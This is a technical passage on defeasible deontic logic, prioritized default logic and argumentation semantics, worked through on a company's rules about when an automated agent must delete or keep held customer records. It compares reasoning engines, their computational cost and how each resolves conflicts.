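The versions differ on whether a permission can help establish a duty. Olivieri and colleagues describe a hospital that forbids opioids for patients with a history of addiction but requires them for terminal cancer patients. Doctors with moral objections may refuse. The duty to treat overrides the ban, and the permission to refuse overrides the duty to treat. In the 2012 logic of Governatori and colleagues, any kind of rule can override an obligation rule, so the permission would override the duty to treat and restore the ban. In the newer version, only obligation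 rules can defend a duty, so the ban stays blocked.

The same difference could arise for the company. Suppose a held record belongs to a long-closed account with an open complaint, and the company has entered r4 > r1 but no priority between r1 and r2. In the 2012 version, r4 removes r1, so r2 establishes a duty to keep the record. In the 2022 version, r4 cannot defend r2, so the agent has permission to keep the record but no duty to. The older version seems preferable here because it protects the record, although the newer one gives the better answer in the hospital case. If the company also enters r2 > r1, both versions give the same result.

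### The held record, line by line

Suppose a record's account closed 24 months ago and the record is not under hold. The engine proves −∂_C hold and discards r2, so no remaining rule opposes r1 and +∂_O delete follows. Counsel then places the record under hold. The facts are now closed24 and hold, and the company has entered r2 > r1.

| Line | Conclusion | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +∂_C closed24 | Fact |
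| 2 | +∂_C hold | Fact |
| 3 | +∂_O not-delete | r2 is applicable by line 2; its only opponent is r1, and r2 > r1 |
| 4 | −∂_O delete | r1 is the only rule for this duty, and it does not beat r2 |
| 5 | +∂_P not-delete | The duty in line 3 implies the permission |
| 6 | −∂_P delete | Deletion is not a duty (line 4), and no rule permits it |

The earlier duty to delete has gone, and an auditor can check each line against the conditions above.

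If the company removes r2 > r1, lines 1 and 2 stay the same, but line 3 fails. r1 is applicable and nothing beats it, so the engine proves −∂_O not-delete. It also proves −∂_O delete, because nothing beats r2. Neither duty follows. (In this version the conflict then has no further effect on conclusions that depend on it, which is called ambiguity blocking; in versions with ambiguity propagation, the doubt spreads.)

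The tags alone do not show that there was a conflict. If no rule mentions renaming files, the engine also proves −∂_O rename and −∂_O not-rename. The justifications differ, because no rule applied to renaming, while two applicable rules on deletion blocked each other. If the software stores only the tags, an agent allowed to do anything that is not forbidden will treat deleting a disputed record like renaming a file. The software should also store the justification, and stop when it contains an applicable opposing rule that no rule has defeated.

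### Blocking a duty without creating another

Now suppose the record is not under hold but has an open complaint, and the company encodes r4 as a defeater:

closed24, complaint ⇝ not-delete

r1 is applicable, but so is r4, and no rule beats r4. The engine therefore proves −∂_O delete. It also proves −∂_O not-delete, because a defeater cannot establish a duty and r2 does not apply. The agent is free to keep the record or delete it.

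This result did not require a priority between r1 and r4. An attacker succeeds unless something beats it, so a support team's guideline suspends a department's standard until someone enters r1 > r4. Leaving out a priority therefore has the effect of favouring whichever rule removes a duty, whatever the authority of its author.

r4 has the same blocking effect if the company encodes it as a permission rule, but the permission itself, +∂_P not-delete, follows only if r4 > r1. This matters if another rule has that permission as a condition. Otherwise, Governatori and colleagues see little difference between the two encodings, except that a permission rule can list several permissions in order of preference. They give the example of the US Copyright Act, under which a copyright owner may recover actual damages or choose statutory damages instead.

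### How long a check takes

An agent that handles customer records may take thousands of actions a day, and checking each one beforehand is practical only if the check reliably finishes in time. Many non-monotonic logics do not guarantee this. For example, cautious reasoning in default logic is Π₂ᵖ-hard even for very simple classes of rules, and every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

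Maher proved in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* (2001) that an engine can compute every conclusion of a defeasible theory without variables in O(N) time, where N is the number of symbols in the theory. Doubling the length of a rulebook therefore roughly doubles the worst-case time, however its exceptions combine.

Maher's algorithm first rewrites the theory as an equivalent one without priorities or defeaters. Whenever it proves a statement, it deletes that statement from the conditions of all rules, and a rule with no conditions left supports its conclusion. Whenever it refutes a statement, it deletes every rule that has the statement as a condition, and a conclusion with no rules left has no support. The algorithm deletes each item at most once, and it stores the rules in linked lists so that each deletion takes a fixed amount of time. The total time is therefore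 proportional to the size of the theory. This holds even with team defeat, because the algorithm settles q by checking only the rules for q and ~q.

The rewriting takes a lot of computation in practice. Removing the priorities alone adds two new atoms for each rule and two new rules for each priority, and replaces each original rule with up to four others. Maher reports that the rewriting made the early implementation noticeably slower on theories that needed it. A company should be able to do most of the rewriting once, when it adopts a rule, because an agent's facts change far more often than its rules.

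In *Houdini (unchained)*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2022) measured the speed of two reasoning engines on an ordinary desktop computer. One test used 500 randomly generated theories, each with 10,000 rules and varying starting facts. Their own engine, Houdini, took 5 milliseconds on average to reason through a theory, and an older one, SPINdle, took 68. Including loading time, the averages were 88 and 350 milliseconds.

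These times are short enough for a check before each action, but they are weak evidence about rulebooks full of exceptions. The generator for that test added no rules with opposite conclusions, so the engines had no conflicts to resolve. In the other test, each new rule had only a 0.25% chance of getting an opposing rule. Maher's theorem covers only his own algorithm, not other programs for the same logic. Houdini goes through the undecided statements repeatedly until nothing changes. This could take longer than linear time on some theories, although Cristani and colleagues observed linear growth in their tests.

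### Available engines and their limits

SPINdle is the longest established of the current engines. *The making of SPINdle* (Lam and Governatori, 2009) presents it as an open-source Java program that can handle theories of over a million rules, with or without deontic modes. According to its SourceForge page, it also lets an encoder declare that two statements exclude each other. The company could declare that the agent cannot both archive and delete a record, and so catch one of the indirect conflicts that a logic without closure misses. Newer versions exist in other programming languages, including Spindle-Rust, which its developers based on a Racket version.

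The first Houdini had no deontic modes. *The architecture of a reasoning system for Defeasible Deontic Logic* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) describes a second version that has them and runs as an online service. In *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*, Governatori (2024) instead wrote the proof conditions as a program for answer-set solvers, general tools that find sets of statements satisfying given rules. An auditor can therefore run the same theory through two independent engines and compare the results. Agreement between the Rust and Racket versions would be weaker evidence, since mistakes in one could have carried over to the other.

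Variables limit all of them. People naturally write r1 for any record X, as closed24(X) ⇒ O delete(X), but in the linear-time result this is shorthand for a separate rule for each record. A rule with k variables and n possible values for each has nᵏ instances. With a million records, r1 has a million instances, and a rule that compares two records has a trillion. Each of the company's six rules concerns a single record, so the engine needs only the instances for the record that the agent is about to touch. Those instances would not be enough for a rule such as "keep a record if any other record of the same customer is held".

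Other versions of the logic do not remove this computational burden. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) develops a variant for very large data sets that runs in linear time when the rules have no variables, but in exponential time in general. If the rules can refer to infinitely many things, an engine may search forever for a proof that does not exist. *Deontic Defeasible Description Logic* (2026), by Casini, Meyer and colleagues, builds on description logic, a family of languages for defining classes and the relations between them. Their method is no harder than ordinary reasoning in the language they extend, but that already takes much longer than linear time.

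Arithmetic is the other common gap. The atom closed24 stands for the result of a date calculation that another program must do before the engine starts. If that program counts from the customer's last login instead of the closing date, checking the proof will not reveal the mistake. r3 also needs a calendar to count two working days. The first Houdini could not handle time or money, but Pasetto, Cristani and colleagues (2023) report that the system now supports numeric constraints. If an engine does not support them, the auditor has to separately test the code that produces the facts.

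## Reaching a verdict with prioritized defaults or arguments

Defeasible logic settles one conclusion at a time. The two main alternatives, default logic and formal argumentation, define whole sets of rules or arguments that a reasoner can accept together. Each set is called an extension, and a conflict that no priority resolves usually produces at least two extensions. An engine built on either approach can therefore return several possible verdicts about one record, and occasionally none.

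### Reiter's defaults

Reiter introduced default logic in 1980. A default has a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a consequent:

Prerequisite : Justification₁, …, Justificationₙ / Consequent

Olson and colleagues, who build their method on Reiter's, describe how an engine uses default rules. The engine starts with a set T of accepted statements. If T proves a default's prerequisite and does not prove the negation of any of its justifications, the engine may add the default's consequent to T. When no other default applies, T is an extension.

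In this notation r1 becomes "closed24 : delete / delete", which means that if the account closed 24 months ago and nothing rules out deletion, deletion follows. The encoder can leave out the O and read the duties off the finished extension. A default is normal when its justification and consequent are the same, as they are here. *On resolving conflicts between arguments* (2022) uses only normal defaults, so its engine checks just whether a rule's conditions hold and whether other rules defeat its conclusion.

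Suppose a record belongs to a long-closed account and is under hold. If the engine applies r1 first, T contains "delete", which blocks r2. If it applies r2 first, T contains "not-delete", which blocks r1. The record therefore has two extensions, one with a duty to delete it and one with a duty not to. *Borhan* (2023), which presents a working engine for prioritized defaults, tests the textbook example of this conflict, in which Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican.

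An encoder could remove the unwanted extension with the "unless" technique, by adding "not-hold" to r1's justifications.

### Priorities between defaults

Brewka's prioritized default logic (1994) leaves the rules unchanged and applies the strongest applicable default at each step. With r2 > r1, it applies r2 first, and only the extension with "not-delete" remains. Brewka and Eiter later proposed a different method for logic programs, which first finds the candidate sets of conclusions, called answer sets, and then selects those that respect the priorities. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, explain the idea behind this method, which is that once a reasoner has jumped to a conclusion, it uses that conclusion everywhere when deciding which rules apply. The two methods give the same result for r1 and r2, but their results can differ when one rule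 triggers another.

Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, also starts with a guess and then checks it. W is the set of facts, D the set of defaults, and a scenario S is any subset of D. Relative to S, a rule is:

- triggered if its condition follows from W and the conclusions of the rules in S;
- conflicted if W and those conclusions contradict its own conclusion;
- defeated if a triggered rule of higher priority has a contrary conclusion.

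The binding rules are the triggered ones that are neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is proper if it contains exactly its own binding rules, S = Binding(S), and its extension is everything that follows from W and the conclusions of S. For the held record, with r2 > r1, there are four scenarios to check:

| S | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rules | r1, r2 | none | r1 | r2 |
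| r1 | r1, r2 | r2 | r1 | none |
| r2 | r1, r2 | r1 | r1 | r2 |
| r1, r2 | r1, r2 | r1, r2 | r1 | none |

Only the scenario containing r2 alone matches its binding rules, so the agent ought to keep the record.

An extension contains the facts as well as the duties. If the agent has already deleted the record, "delete" is in W and therefore in every extension, so an engine that treats everything in an extension as a duty would report a duty to delete. The encoding has to distinguish facts from duties.

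Horty adds a further condition, groundedness, to exclude rules that support only themselves, such as "if A, then A". Defeasible logic gave no verdict on the earlier loop between a copy and its original. With groundedness, neither record counts as held, so r1 applies.

Some sets of rules have no proper scenario. Suppose the board adds a stronger rule that anyone who finds a record due for deletion must keep it for review, encoded as "delete → not-delete". If r1 is in the scenario, it triggers the new rule, which defeats r1. If r1 is left out, nothing triggers the new rule, so r1 is binding. Horty suggests banning such cycles, generalising the definition of a proper scenario, or accepting that some sets of rules have none. Software must at least detect these cases, because a test for whether deletion is in every extension is trivially true when there are no extensions, and so is the same test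 for keeping the record.

### Rules that switch off other rules

Horty also lets a rule conclude that another rule is out of play, written Out(r). His example is a Colonel who orders a soldier to ignore a Major's command. The Colonel is giving no view on what the Major wanted done. r4 fits this form well:

closed24, complaint → Out(r1)

The engine can no longer trigger r1 for a record with an open complaint, and no duty to keep the record arises. But r4 comes from the support team (rank 1) and r1 from the department (rank 2), so a weaker rule has excluded a stronger one. Horty's system allows this, though the philosopher John Pollock rejected it. Horty defends it in general but accepts that a chain of command may need to prevent it, and he tentatively suggests writing protection against exclusion into the stronger rule. Rule r1 would then conclude "delete, and r1 is not out", which contradicts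 r4's conclusion, so r1 defeats r4 by rank.

Researchers have begun to build these definitions into artificial agents. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) applies them to agents that should be sensitive to moral reasons, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) combines them with an agent that learns from rewards.

### Arguments and attacks

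Dung's theory of 1995 needs only a list of arguments and a list of which attacks which. What the arguments contain does not matter to the calculation. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument, and it is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. An admissible set is complete if it also contains every argument it defends. From these definitions come the three semantics that an encoder is most likely to meet:

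- The grounded extension is the smallest complete set.
- A preferred extension is a complete set that no other complete set contains.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

Take a record of a long-closed account that is in the hold register and also has a release notice. There are four arguments:

- A: the account closed 24 months ago, so delete (r1).
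- H: the record is in the register, so it is held (r5).
- B: the record is in the register, so it is held, so do not delete (r5, then r2).
- N: the record has a release notice, so it is not held (r6).

H and N attack each other because neither r5 nor r6 has priority over the other. N also attacks B, which relies on H. B attacks A, but A's attack on B fails because r2 > r1.

To find the grounded extension, the engine collects the arguments that have no attackers, then keeps adding those that the collected arguments defend until nothing changes. Here every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty and the engine reaches no verdict. There are two preferred extensions, both of which are also stable. One contains H and B, because H defends the set against N, and it requires the agent to keep the record. The other contains N and A, and it requires deletion. Horty's logic gives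 the same two outcomes.

If the company enters r6 > r5, H's attack on N fails. N now has no attackers, so the engine collects it first. N defeats B, the only threat to A, so the engine collects A next. All three semantics now give the verdict "delete".

Preferred and stable semantics can give different results. Under a rule that requires keeping any record due for deletion, the argument "delete, so keep" attacks its own first step. No stable extension then exists, and the only preferred extension is empty. An empty extension is easier for software to handle safely than no extension.

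### Building arguments from rules

Drawing up the list of attacks by hand would invite mistakes. ASPIC+ is a framework that builds the arguments and attacks from facts, strict rules and defeasible rules. Young, Modgil and Rodrigues (2018), in *Prioritised Default Logic as Argumentation with Partial Order Default Priorities*, set out its three kinds of attack:

| Attack | Target | Company example |
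|---|---|---|
| Undermining | An uncertain premise | The register entry is for a different customer |
| Rebutting | The conclusion of a defeasible rule | The record is held, so r1's conclusion is wrong |
| Undercutting | The step from condition to conclusion | r1 does not apply while a complaint is open |

An attack becomes a defeat if it succeeds once the engine applies priorities. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018) argues that rebutting attacks need priorities and undercutting attacks do not. An undercutter already expresses a preference for not drawing the inference, so weighing it against the rule again would contradict it. The paper's example is an object that looks red under a red light. The light gives no reason to think the object has another colour, but it removes the reason to think it is red.

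Because r4 is an undercutter, it suspends r1 whatever their ranks. The encoder can make the ranking count again by adding a rule that team guidelines do not suspend department standards. That rule attacks r4's conclusion, and priorities do apply to this attack.

An argument can attack another only through its final conclusion. Suppose another rule says that staff may archive records that are not held. N attacks B, but an argument that extends N to conclude "staff may archive this record" does not. Without this restriction, every extension of N would also attack B, and an auditor would have to read them all.

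ASPIC+ also comes with conditions which guarantee that every complete extension contains all the sub-arguments of its arguments, and that its conclusions are consistent and include everything that follows from them by strict rules. An encoder who writes a framework from scratch has to prove these properties for it.

### Last link and weakest link

The company ranks rules, but the engine must compare arguments, which can each contain several rules. Under the last-link principle, the engine compares the final rule of each argument, while under the weakest-link principle, it compares the lowest-ranked rule of each.

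Suppose the support team maintains the hold register, so the company gives r5 rank 1. A record of a long-closed account is in the register and has no release notice. The argument for keeping it uses r5 (rank 1) and then r2 (rank 3), and the argument for deleting it uses r1 (rank 2). Last link compares r2 with r1, and r2 ranks higher, so the agent keeps the record. Weakest link compares r5 with r1, and r1 ranks higher, so the agent deletes a record that the board ordered it to preserve.

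The last-link principle fits this case better because a board policy conflicts with a department standard, and the register only establishes that the policy applies. The weakest-link principle is better suited to chains of evidence. For example, if the only sign of a hold were an unsigned email, the board's authority over r2 would not make the email more reliable.

Even "weakest link" has more than one definition. Beirlaen and Straßer (2018), in *A structured argumentation framework for detaching conditional obligations*, define it as the lowest rank anywhere in the argument. Liao and colleagues ignore the rules that both arguments share. Suppose one rule requires notifying the customer about a held record (rank 2), another forbids it (rank 3), and both arguments rely on r5 (rank 1). The arguments tie under the first definition, but the prohibition wins under the second because r5 is ignored.

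### The order puzzle

Liao and colleagues use a puzzle from Horty to compare three procedures for ranked norms. In the puzzle, it is winter and Corporal O'Reilly has three orders. The Captain says that in winter the heating should be on (priority 1). The Major says that in winter the window should stay shut (priority 2). The Colonel says that whenever the heating is on, the window should be open (priority 3).

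**Greedy** applies the strongest norm whose condition holds and whose conclusion causes no conflict. The Colonel's order does not apply at first because nothing has established that the heating is on. Greedy therefore applies the Major's order, then the Captain's. The Colonel's condition now holds, but opening the window would contradict an earlier conclusion.

**Reduction** tests a guessed outcome. If the guess is "heating on, window open", all three conditions hold, so Reduction drops them and runs Greedy on three plain commands: open (3), shut (2), heat (1). Greedy returns "heating on, window open", which confirms the guess. The guess "heating on, window shut" fails because it leads to the same three commands and therefore the same result.

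**Optimization** goes through the norms from strongest to weakest and keeps each one it can add without causing a conflict. It keeps the Colonel's and the Major's orders, which are compatible as long as nothing requires heating. It discards the Captain's order because adding it would make the other two conflict.

The last column of the table applies the same procedures to the register example, with r5 at rank 1.

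| Procedure | Order puzzle | Order set aside | Record in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Heating on, window shut | Colonel's | Held; delete |
| Reduction | Heating on, window open | Major's | Held; keep |
| Optimization | Window shut | Captain's | Delete |

Greedy takes little computation and always gives exactly one outcome if no two norms have equal rank. However, a low-ranking norm can trigger a high-ranking one too late. In the company's case, Greedy classifies the record as held but still requires the agent to delete it.

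Reduction resolves the conflict over the window by comparing the two officers who disagree. It can return several outcomes, or none, even when every norm has a different rank. Suppose a guideline says to keep a record (1), a standard says not to keep it (2), anyone who keeps a record must keep its log (3), and anyone who keeps the log must keep the record (4), where higher numbers take priority. Reduction accepts keeping both the record and the log, because each of the last two rules satisfies the other's condition, but it also accepts not keeping the record.

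Optimization gives the intuitive result in an example by Hansen (2007). Your mother tells you not to drive if you drink, your best friend asks you to drive if you go to the party, and an acquaintance asks you to have a drink there. You go to the party. Hansen thinks you should clearly drive and turn down the drink. You would drink and drive under Greedy, and drink but not drive under Reduction.

But Optimization can discard too much. If a weak norm triggers two stronger norms that conflict with each other, Optimization drops the weak one, even though the ranking would have settled the conflict. It is also unsuitable for classification rules, because an engine should not decide what is true based on which answer makes the duties easier to reconcile. In the register example, it avoids the clash by discarding r5, so the record no longer counts as held. Liao and colleagues restrict all three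 procedures to norms that impose duties, and they do not claim that any of the three is the right logic.

### How the formalisms correspond

Dung showed that default logic is a form of argumentation, since Reiter's extensions match stable extensions for a suitable choice of arguments. Liao and colleagues prove similar results for ranked norms. Under stable semantics, Greedy matches the weakest-link principle, Reduction matches last link, and Optimization matches weakest link with extra defeats added. The proofs require that no two norms have equal rank. In one of their examples with ties, Greedy gives two outcomes but weakest-link argumentation gives three. The company's rules also have ties, since r2 and r3 share a rank and r5 and r6 have no rank.

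In *Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic*, Young, Modgil and Rodrigues (2015) found that none of the standard ASPIC+ ways of comparing arguments exactly reproduced Brewka's logic. They designed a new comparison that accounts for when each rule becomes applicable, and later extended it to incomplete rankings.

Defeasible logic also has an argumentation version. Its ambiguity-propagating variant corresponds to grounded semantics, while the ambiguity-blocking variant needs a different definition of when an argument is acceptable. *A Deontic Argumentation Framework Based on Deontic Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret, 2018) extends this work to obligations and permissions. It allows infinite arguments, which can attack but can never establish anything, so the looping argument about the copy and its original can still block r1.

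They also assume that someone has already translated the priorities into ordinary rules. Without that step, different systems can give different results. Defeasible logic concludes that the platypus is a mammal because it allows team defeat. If an ASPIC+ engine compares the same arguments in pairs, each argument for "mammal" still has one opponent that it does not outrank. The grounded extension is then empty, and there are two preferred extensions, one for "mammal" and one against. Horty's definitions give the same result as defeasible logic here, because both opposing rules count as defeated.

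### What each semantics costs to compute

An engine can find the grounded extension in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows at most as a fixed power of the number of arguments. Preferred semantics is harder. Deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred extension is NP-complete, and deciding whether it belongs to all of them is Π₂ᵖ-complete. All known algorithms for either problem take exponential time in the worst case. One reason is that there can be so many preferred extensions. Twenty separate pairs of arguments that attack each other, like H and N, give 2²⁰ of them, over a million.

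The grounded calculation can also become slow, because there may be far more arguments than rules. If a conclusion takes twenty steps and two rules support each step, forty rules produce over a million arguments for it. Maher's linear-time algorithm for defeasible logic avoids this because it never lists the arguments.

Liao and colleagues warn that computing Reduction or Optimization through stable semantics takes a lot of computation for large systems, while Greedy is efficient. Optimization has this problem because it is computed through arguments, whereas its own definition needs only one pass through the ranked norms. This should not be a problem for the company at present, since a single record produces at most five arguments from the encoded rules.

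### Choosing an engine

If an agent makes thousands of checks and the company has ranked nearly all its conflicting rules, defeasible logic is the natural choice because it is fast and gives one set of conclusions. Grounded semantics is a reasonable alternative for a company that wants more caution. Grounded semantics gives no verdict on the record with both a register entry and a release notice, whereas ambiguity-blocking defeasible logic refutes "hold" and concludes that the record must be deleted.

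Default logic and preferred semantics are more useful to the people who maintain the rules than to an agent that follows them. When a priority is missing, these engines can return two extensions for one record, and the rule owner can see which alternatives are left open. An agent would need a further policy to choose between the extensions before acting, so these engines are better suited to testing than to a check before each action.

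The choice of system also depends on the content of the rules. Clauses that suspend other clauses are easiest to write as undercutters or with Horty's Out. Sometimes any two of three duties are compatible but all three together are not, as when a maintenance window has time for only two of three jobs. Beirlaen and Straßer's framework combines such duties into joint arguments and, if they have priorities 1, 2 and 3, sets aside only the duty with priority 1. In defeasible logic, the encoder would have to add the three-way conflict by hand, because no two of the duties conflict. ASPIC+ is useful if auditors will need to see the objections to a decision as well as its grounds, because it already represents both as arguments.

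The order puzzle is a good acceptance test for whichever engine the company prefers, because it needs only three rules and reveals a choice that the documentation may not cover. The encoder should run it twice in defeasible deontic logic, changing the Colonel's condition each time. If the condition is "heating is obligatory", the result is an obligation to have the heating on and the window open, as in Reduction. If the condition is "the heating is on", the heating is still obligatory, but the window must be shut until somebody turns the heating on and open after that.

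## Deciding what follows when a conflict stays unresolved

A company is unlikely to rank every pair of rules that can conflict, so the engine will have no priority for resolving some conflicts. Two engines can then give an agent different instructions from the same rules and facts, because each has its own semantics, or definition of which conclusions follow.

### One record, two verdicts

Take again the record of a long-closed account that is in the hold register and also has a release notice. The company has set no priority between r5 and r6, but it has entered r2 > r1. The version of defeasible logic described earlier reaches its verdict in three steps:

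1. r5 and r6 both apply and neither beats the other, so the engine proves −∂_C hold and −∂_C not-hold.
2. r2 applies only to held records, so the engine discards it.
3. Nothing else opposes r1, so +∂_O delete follows.

A statement is ambiguous if there is support both for and against it and no priority decides between the two. Here "hold" is ambiguous, but ambiguity blocking confines the doubt to step 1, so the agent must still delete the record.

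An engine that stops only when it finds an undefeated opposing rule would miss this case. It has discarded r2, so the justification for deleting the record contains no applicable opposing rule. To find the conflict, the engine has to trace why r2 was discarded.

Under ambiguity propagation, the doubt carries over to deletion. Lam, Governatori and Riveret, in *On ASPIC+ and Defeasible Logic*, write +δ for "proved" in this version and +σ for "supported". A statement is supported if a chain of rules leads to it and no rule in the chain loses to a stronger applicable rule. The proof condition for +δq is the one for +∂q with δ in place of ∂, except in how it treats opposing rules. For every rule s for ~q, either some condition of s lacks even support (−σ), or a rule for q with proved conditions (+δ) beats s. In symbols:

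∀s ∈ R[~q]: either ∃a ∈ A(s): −σa, or ∃t ∈ R_sd[q] such that t > s and ∀a ∈ A(t): +δa

Under ambiguity blocking, a rule can attack only if the engine has not refuted any of its conditions. Under ambiguity propagation, the conditions only need support, which r2's condition has, so r2 can attack.

| | Ambiguity blocking | Ambiguity propagation |
|---|---|---|
| hold | Refuted | Supported, not proved |
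| r2 | Discarded | Still attacks r1 |
| O not-delete | Refuted | Supported, not proved |
| O delete | Proved | Supported, not proved |

As the earlier calculation showed, grounded semantics also derives neither duty. Lam and colleagues note that it matches ambiguity propagation without team defeat. But argumentation semantics can also be given for ambiguity blocking, as Governatori, Maher and colleagues do in *Argumentation semantics for defeasible logic*. An auditor who hears that an engine "uses argumentation" therefore still has to ask whether it blocks or propagates ambiguity.

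Propagation does not fully protect the record, because it creates no duty to keep the record. The company would also need an instruction, such as one to ask counsel whenever both duties have support but neither is proved.

### Should an unresolved argument still count?

In *Annotated Defeasible Logic*, Governatori and Maher (2017) discuss a criminal case with the same structure. One piece of evidence suggests that the defendant was responsible, and an equally reliable piece suggests the opposite. Responsibility would establish guilt, but the law presumes innocence. Ambiguity blocking gives the verdict "not guilty", while propagation leaves both guilt and innocence unproved. They consider propagation the better model of proof beyond reasonable doubt, because nobody has refuted the evidence of responsibility.

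Prakken makes a related point in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning* about what Makinson and Schlechta call "zombie arguments". Dixon, like Nixon in the earlier example, is both a Quaker and a Republican, so it is unclear whether he is a pacifist. Pacifists do not own guns, but Dixon lives in Chicago, which the example treats as a weak reason to think he owns one. A reasoner who drops both arguments about pacifism as soon as they clash will conclude that Dixon owns a gun. Prakken objects that the argument that Dixon is a pacifist is neither justified nor fully dead, so it should still count against that conclusion. The argument that our record is held, and so must stay, is also a zombie argument.

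The main drawback of propagation is that it leaves more cases undecided. In *A Flexible Framework for Defeasible Logics*, Antoniou, Billington and colleagues prove that every conclusion that follows under propagation also follows under blocking, but not the other way round. They suggest that propagation may be preferable when a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences. If the hold register is full of out-of-date entries, somebody will have to examine each affected record. The theorem does not cover rules that depend on a failure to prove something. For example, the rule "if deletion is not obligatory, notify the customer" applies to our record under propagation but not under blocking.

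A company cannot easily make an engine built to block ambiguity propagate it instead, or the reverse. *Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics* (2012) proves that neither kind of logic can simulate the other once people add rules, so a translation between them could stop working at the next policy update. *Interdefinability of defeasible logic and logic programming under the well-founded semantics* (2011) points out that the well-founded semantics, a common one for logic programs, propagates ambiguity. Someone who writes the rules directly as a logic program under that semantics therefore gets propagation by default, perhaps without intending it.

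### Credulous and sceptical acceptance

Preferred semantics and default logic each return two extensions for our record, one requiring deletion and one forbidding it. *Skepticism and floating conclusions* (Horty, 2002) compares three ways to draw conclusions from several extensions.

A credulous reasoner can pick one extension arbitrarily. People often do something like this, but the choice may vary between reasoners, or for the same reasoner over time. The agent could delete a record on Monday and keep an identical one on Tuesday, and an auditor could not reproduce either decision from the rules.

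A credulous reasoner can also accept every statement that appears in at least one extension. For our record, this means accepting both duties. Horty considers reading each result as "there is good reason to believe" the statement, which avoids the contradiction but leaves open what to conclude. A list of these statements could still help the people who maintain the rules.

A sceptical reasoner accepts only what every extension supports. Horty finds this the most promising option. For our record, it yields neither duty. The reasoner can accept either the arguments that all extensions share or the conclusions they share, and the results can differ.

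### Floating conclusions

Suppose the company usually has its Dublin office handle the records of EU customers, but not records under US contracts. Both the Dublin office and the rest of the company must encrypt the records they handle:

- eu ⇒ dublin
- us-contract ⇒ not-dublin
- dublin ⇒ O encrypt
- not-dublin ⇒ O encrypt

One customer lives in the EU and has a US contract, and no priority determines who handles the record. The two preferred extensions both contain the duty to encrypt, but the arguments for it are incompatible, so the duty is a floating conclusion. A reasoner accepts it if the conclusion only has to appear in every extension, but not if the same argument for it must appear in every extension.

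Ambiguity-blocking defeasible logic refutes both "dublin" and "not-dublin", so it discards both encryption rules and derives no duty to encrypt. In the ambiguity-propagating variant, the duty is supported but not proved. The grounded extension also excludes the duty, because each argument for encryption depends on a step that an opposing argument attacks.

| Method | Record with register entry and release notice | EU customer with US contract |
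|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity blocking | Duty to delete | No duty to encrypt |
| Ambiguity propagation | Neither duty | No duty to encrypt |
| Grounded semantics | Neither duty | No duty to encrypt |
| Arguments in every preferred extension | Neither duty | No duty to encrypt |
| Conclusions in every preferred extension | Neither duty | Duty to encrypt |
| Conclusions in some preferred extension | Both duties | Duty to encrypt |

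Readers cannot tell from the word "sceptical" in an engine's documentation which of these methods it uses. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) tests sceptical acceptance by looking for an admissible set that contains an argument for the conclusion and has no attacker belonging to any admissible set. The duty to encrypt fails that test because each argument for it has an attacker in the other preferred extension.

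#### Horty's objection

Horty describes someone whose parents are both about to die, each leaving half a million dollars. This person wants to put a large deposit on a yacht, but will lose it unless they inherit half a million. Their extremely reliable brother writes that he will get their father's money and the person will get their mother's. Their equally reliable sister writes that she will get their mother's money and the person will get their father's. The person inherits half a million whichever sibling is right.

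Horty would not pay the deposit. At least one sibling must be wrong, so both might be, and each might inherit from one parent, leaving nothing for the would-be buyer. The brother's letter alone would have justified buying. If the sister's letter lowers our confidence at all, a floating conclusion is less secure than one that rests on a single unopposed argument. Anyone who accepts floating conclusions assumes that one of the extensions is correct, and Horty sees no reason why a sceptic must assume this.

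Horty considers two objections. The first is that each letter makes two separate claims, so an encoder should enter four statements. This produces four extensions, and the buyer inherits nothing in one of them, so the inheritance no longer follows. Horty calls this "wishful formalization", because it adjusts the inputs until the logic gives the desired output. The second is that many people would risk a one-dollar deposit, so the example depends on the stakes. Horty replies that logics would then need more grades than "follows" and "does not follow", with floating conclusions in between.

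#### Replies to Horty

Prakken agrees with Horty about several examples but attributes the problem to missing premises. Suppose one witness says the suspect stabbed the victim and another says the suspect shot the victim. Both accounts imply that the suspect killed the victim, but the disagreement makes both witnesses less credible. If the encoder adds a rule that contradictory witnesses undercut each other, the floating conclusion that the suspect killed the victim no longer follows.

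In other cases, Prakken finds nothing wrong with the conclusion. Brygt Rykkje was born in the Netherlands, which suggests he is Dutch, and has a Norwegian name, which suggests he is Norwegian. Either nationality suggests that he likes ice skating, and the conflict does not make the underlying statistics less reliable. In Prakken's legal example, a norm has two possible interpretations that both make the defendant liable, and the judge has no reason to choose between them. A company may face the same situation when two departments read a clause differently but both readings require the same action.

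Horty could answer that Prakken is also adjusting the inputs. Prakken acknowledges this danger and asks for general principles for when an encoder should add such rules. *On Floating Conclusions* (Schuster, Broersen and Prakken, 2023) tests five explanations on ten examples. Most of the explanations fit certain examples well, but none fits all ten. The paper then proposes some general principles and accepts floating conclusions by default, with two exceptions.

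The first exception applies when there is a plausible compromise that does not support the conclusion. If Mary works in Vancouver and her spouse works in Toronto, she probably lives in one of those cities, since nobody could commute from a point in between. But if Carol works in Alexandria, Virginia, and her spouse works in College Park, Maryland, the couple may well live in between, in Washington. The other exception covers conflicts that discredit the sources, as with the two witnesses. Schuster and colleagues judged the examples by informally asking people, mostly academics, so the evidence for these exceptions is fairly weak.

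By these criteria, the company should accept the duty to encrypt. The customer's address and the contract remain reliable facts, even though they support different conclusions about which office handles the record. "Dublin handles the record" and "Dublin does not handle the record" also cannot both be false, whereas the two siblings' statements could both be false.

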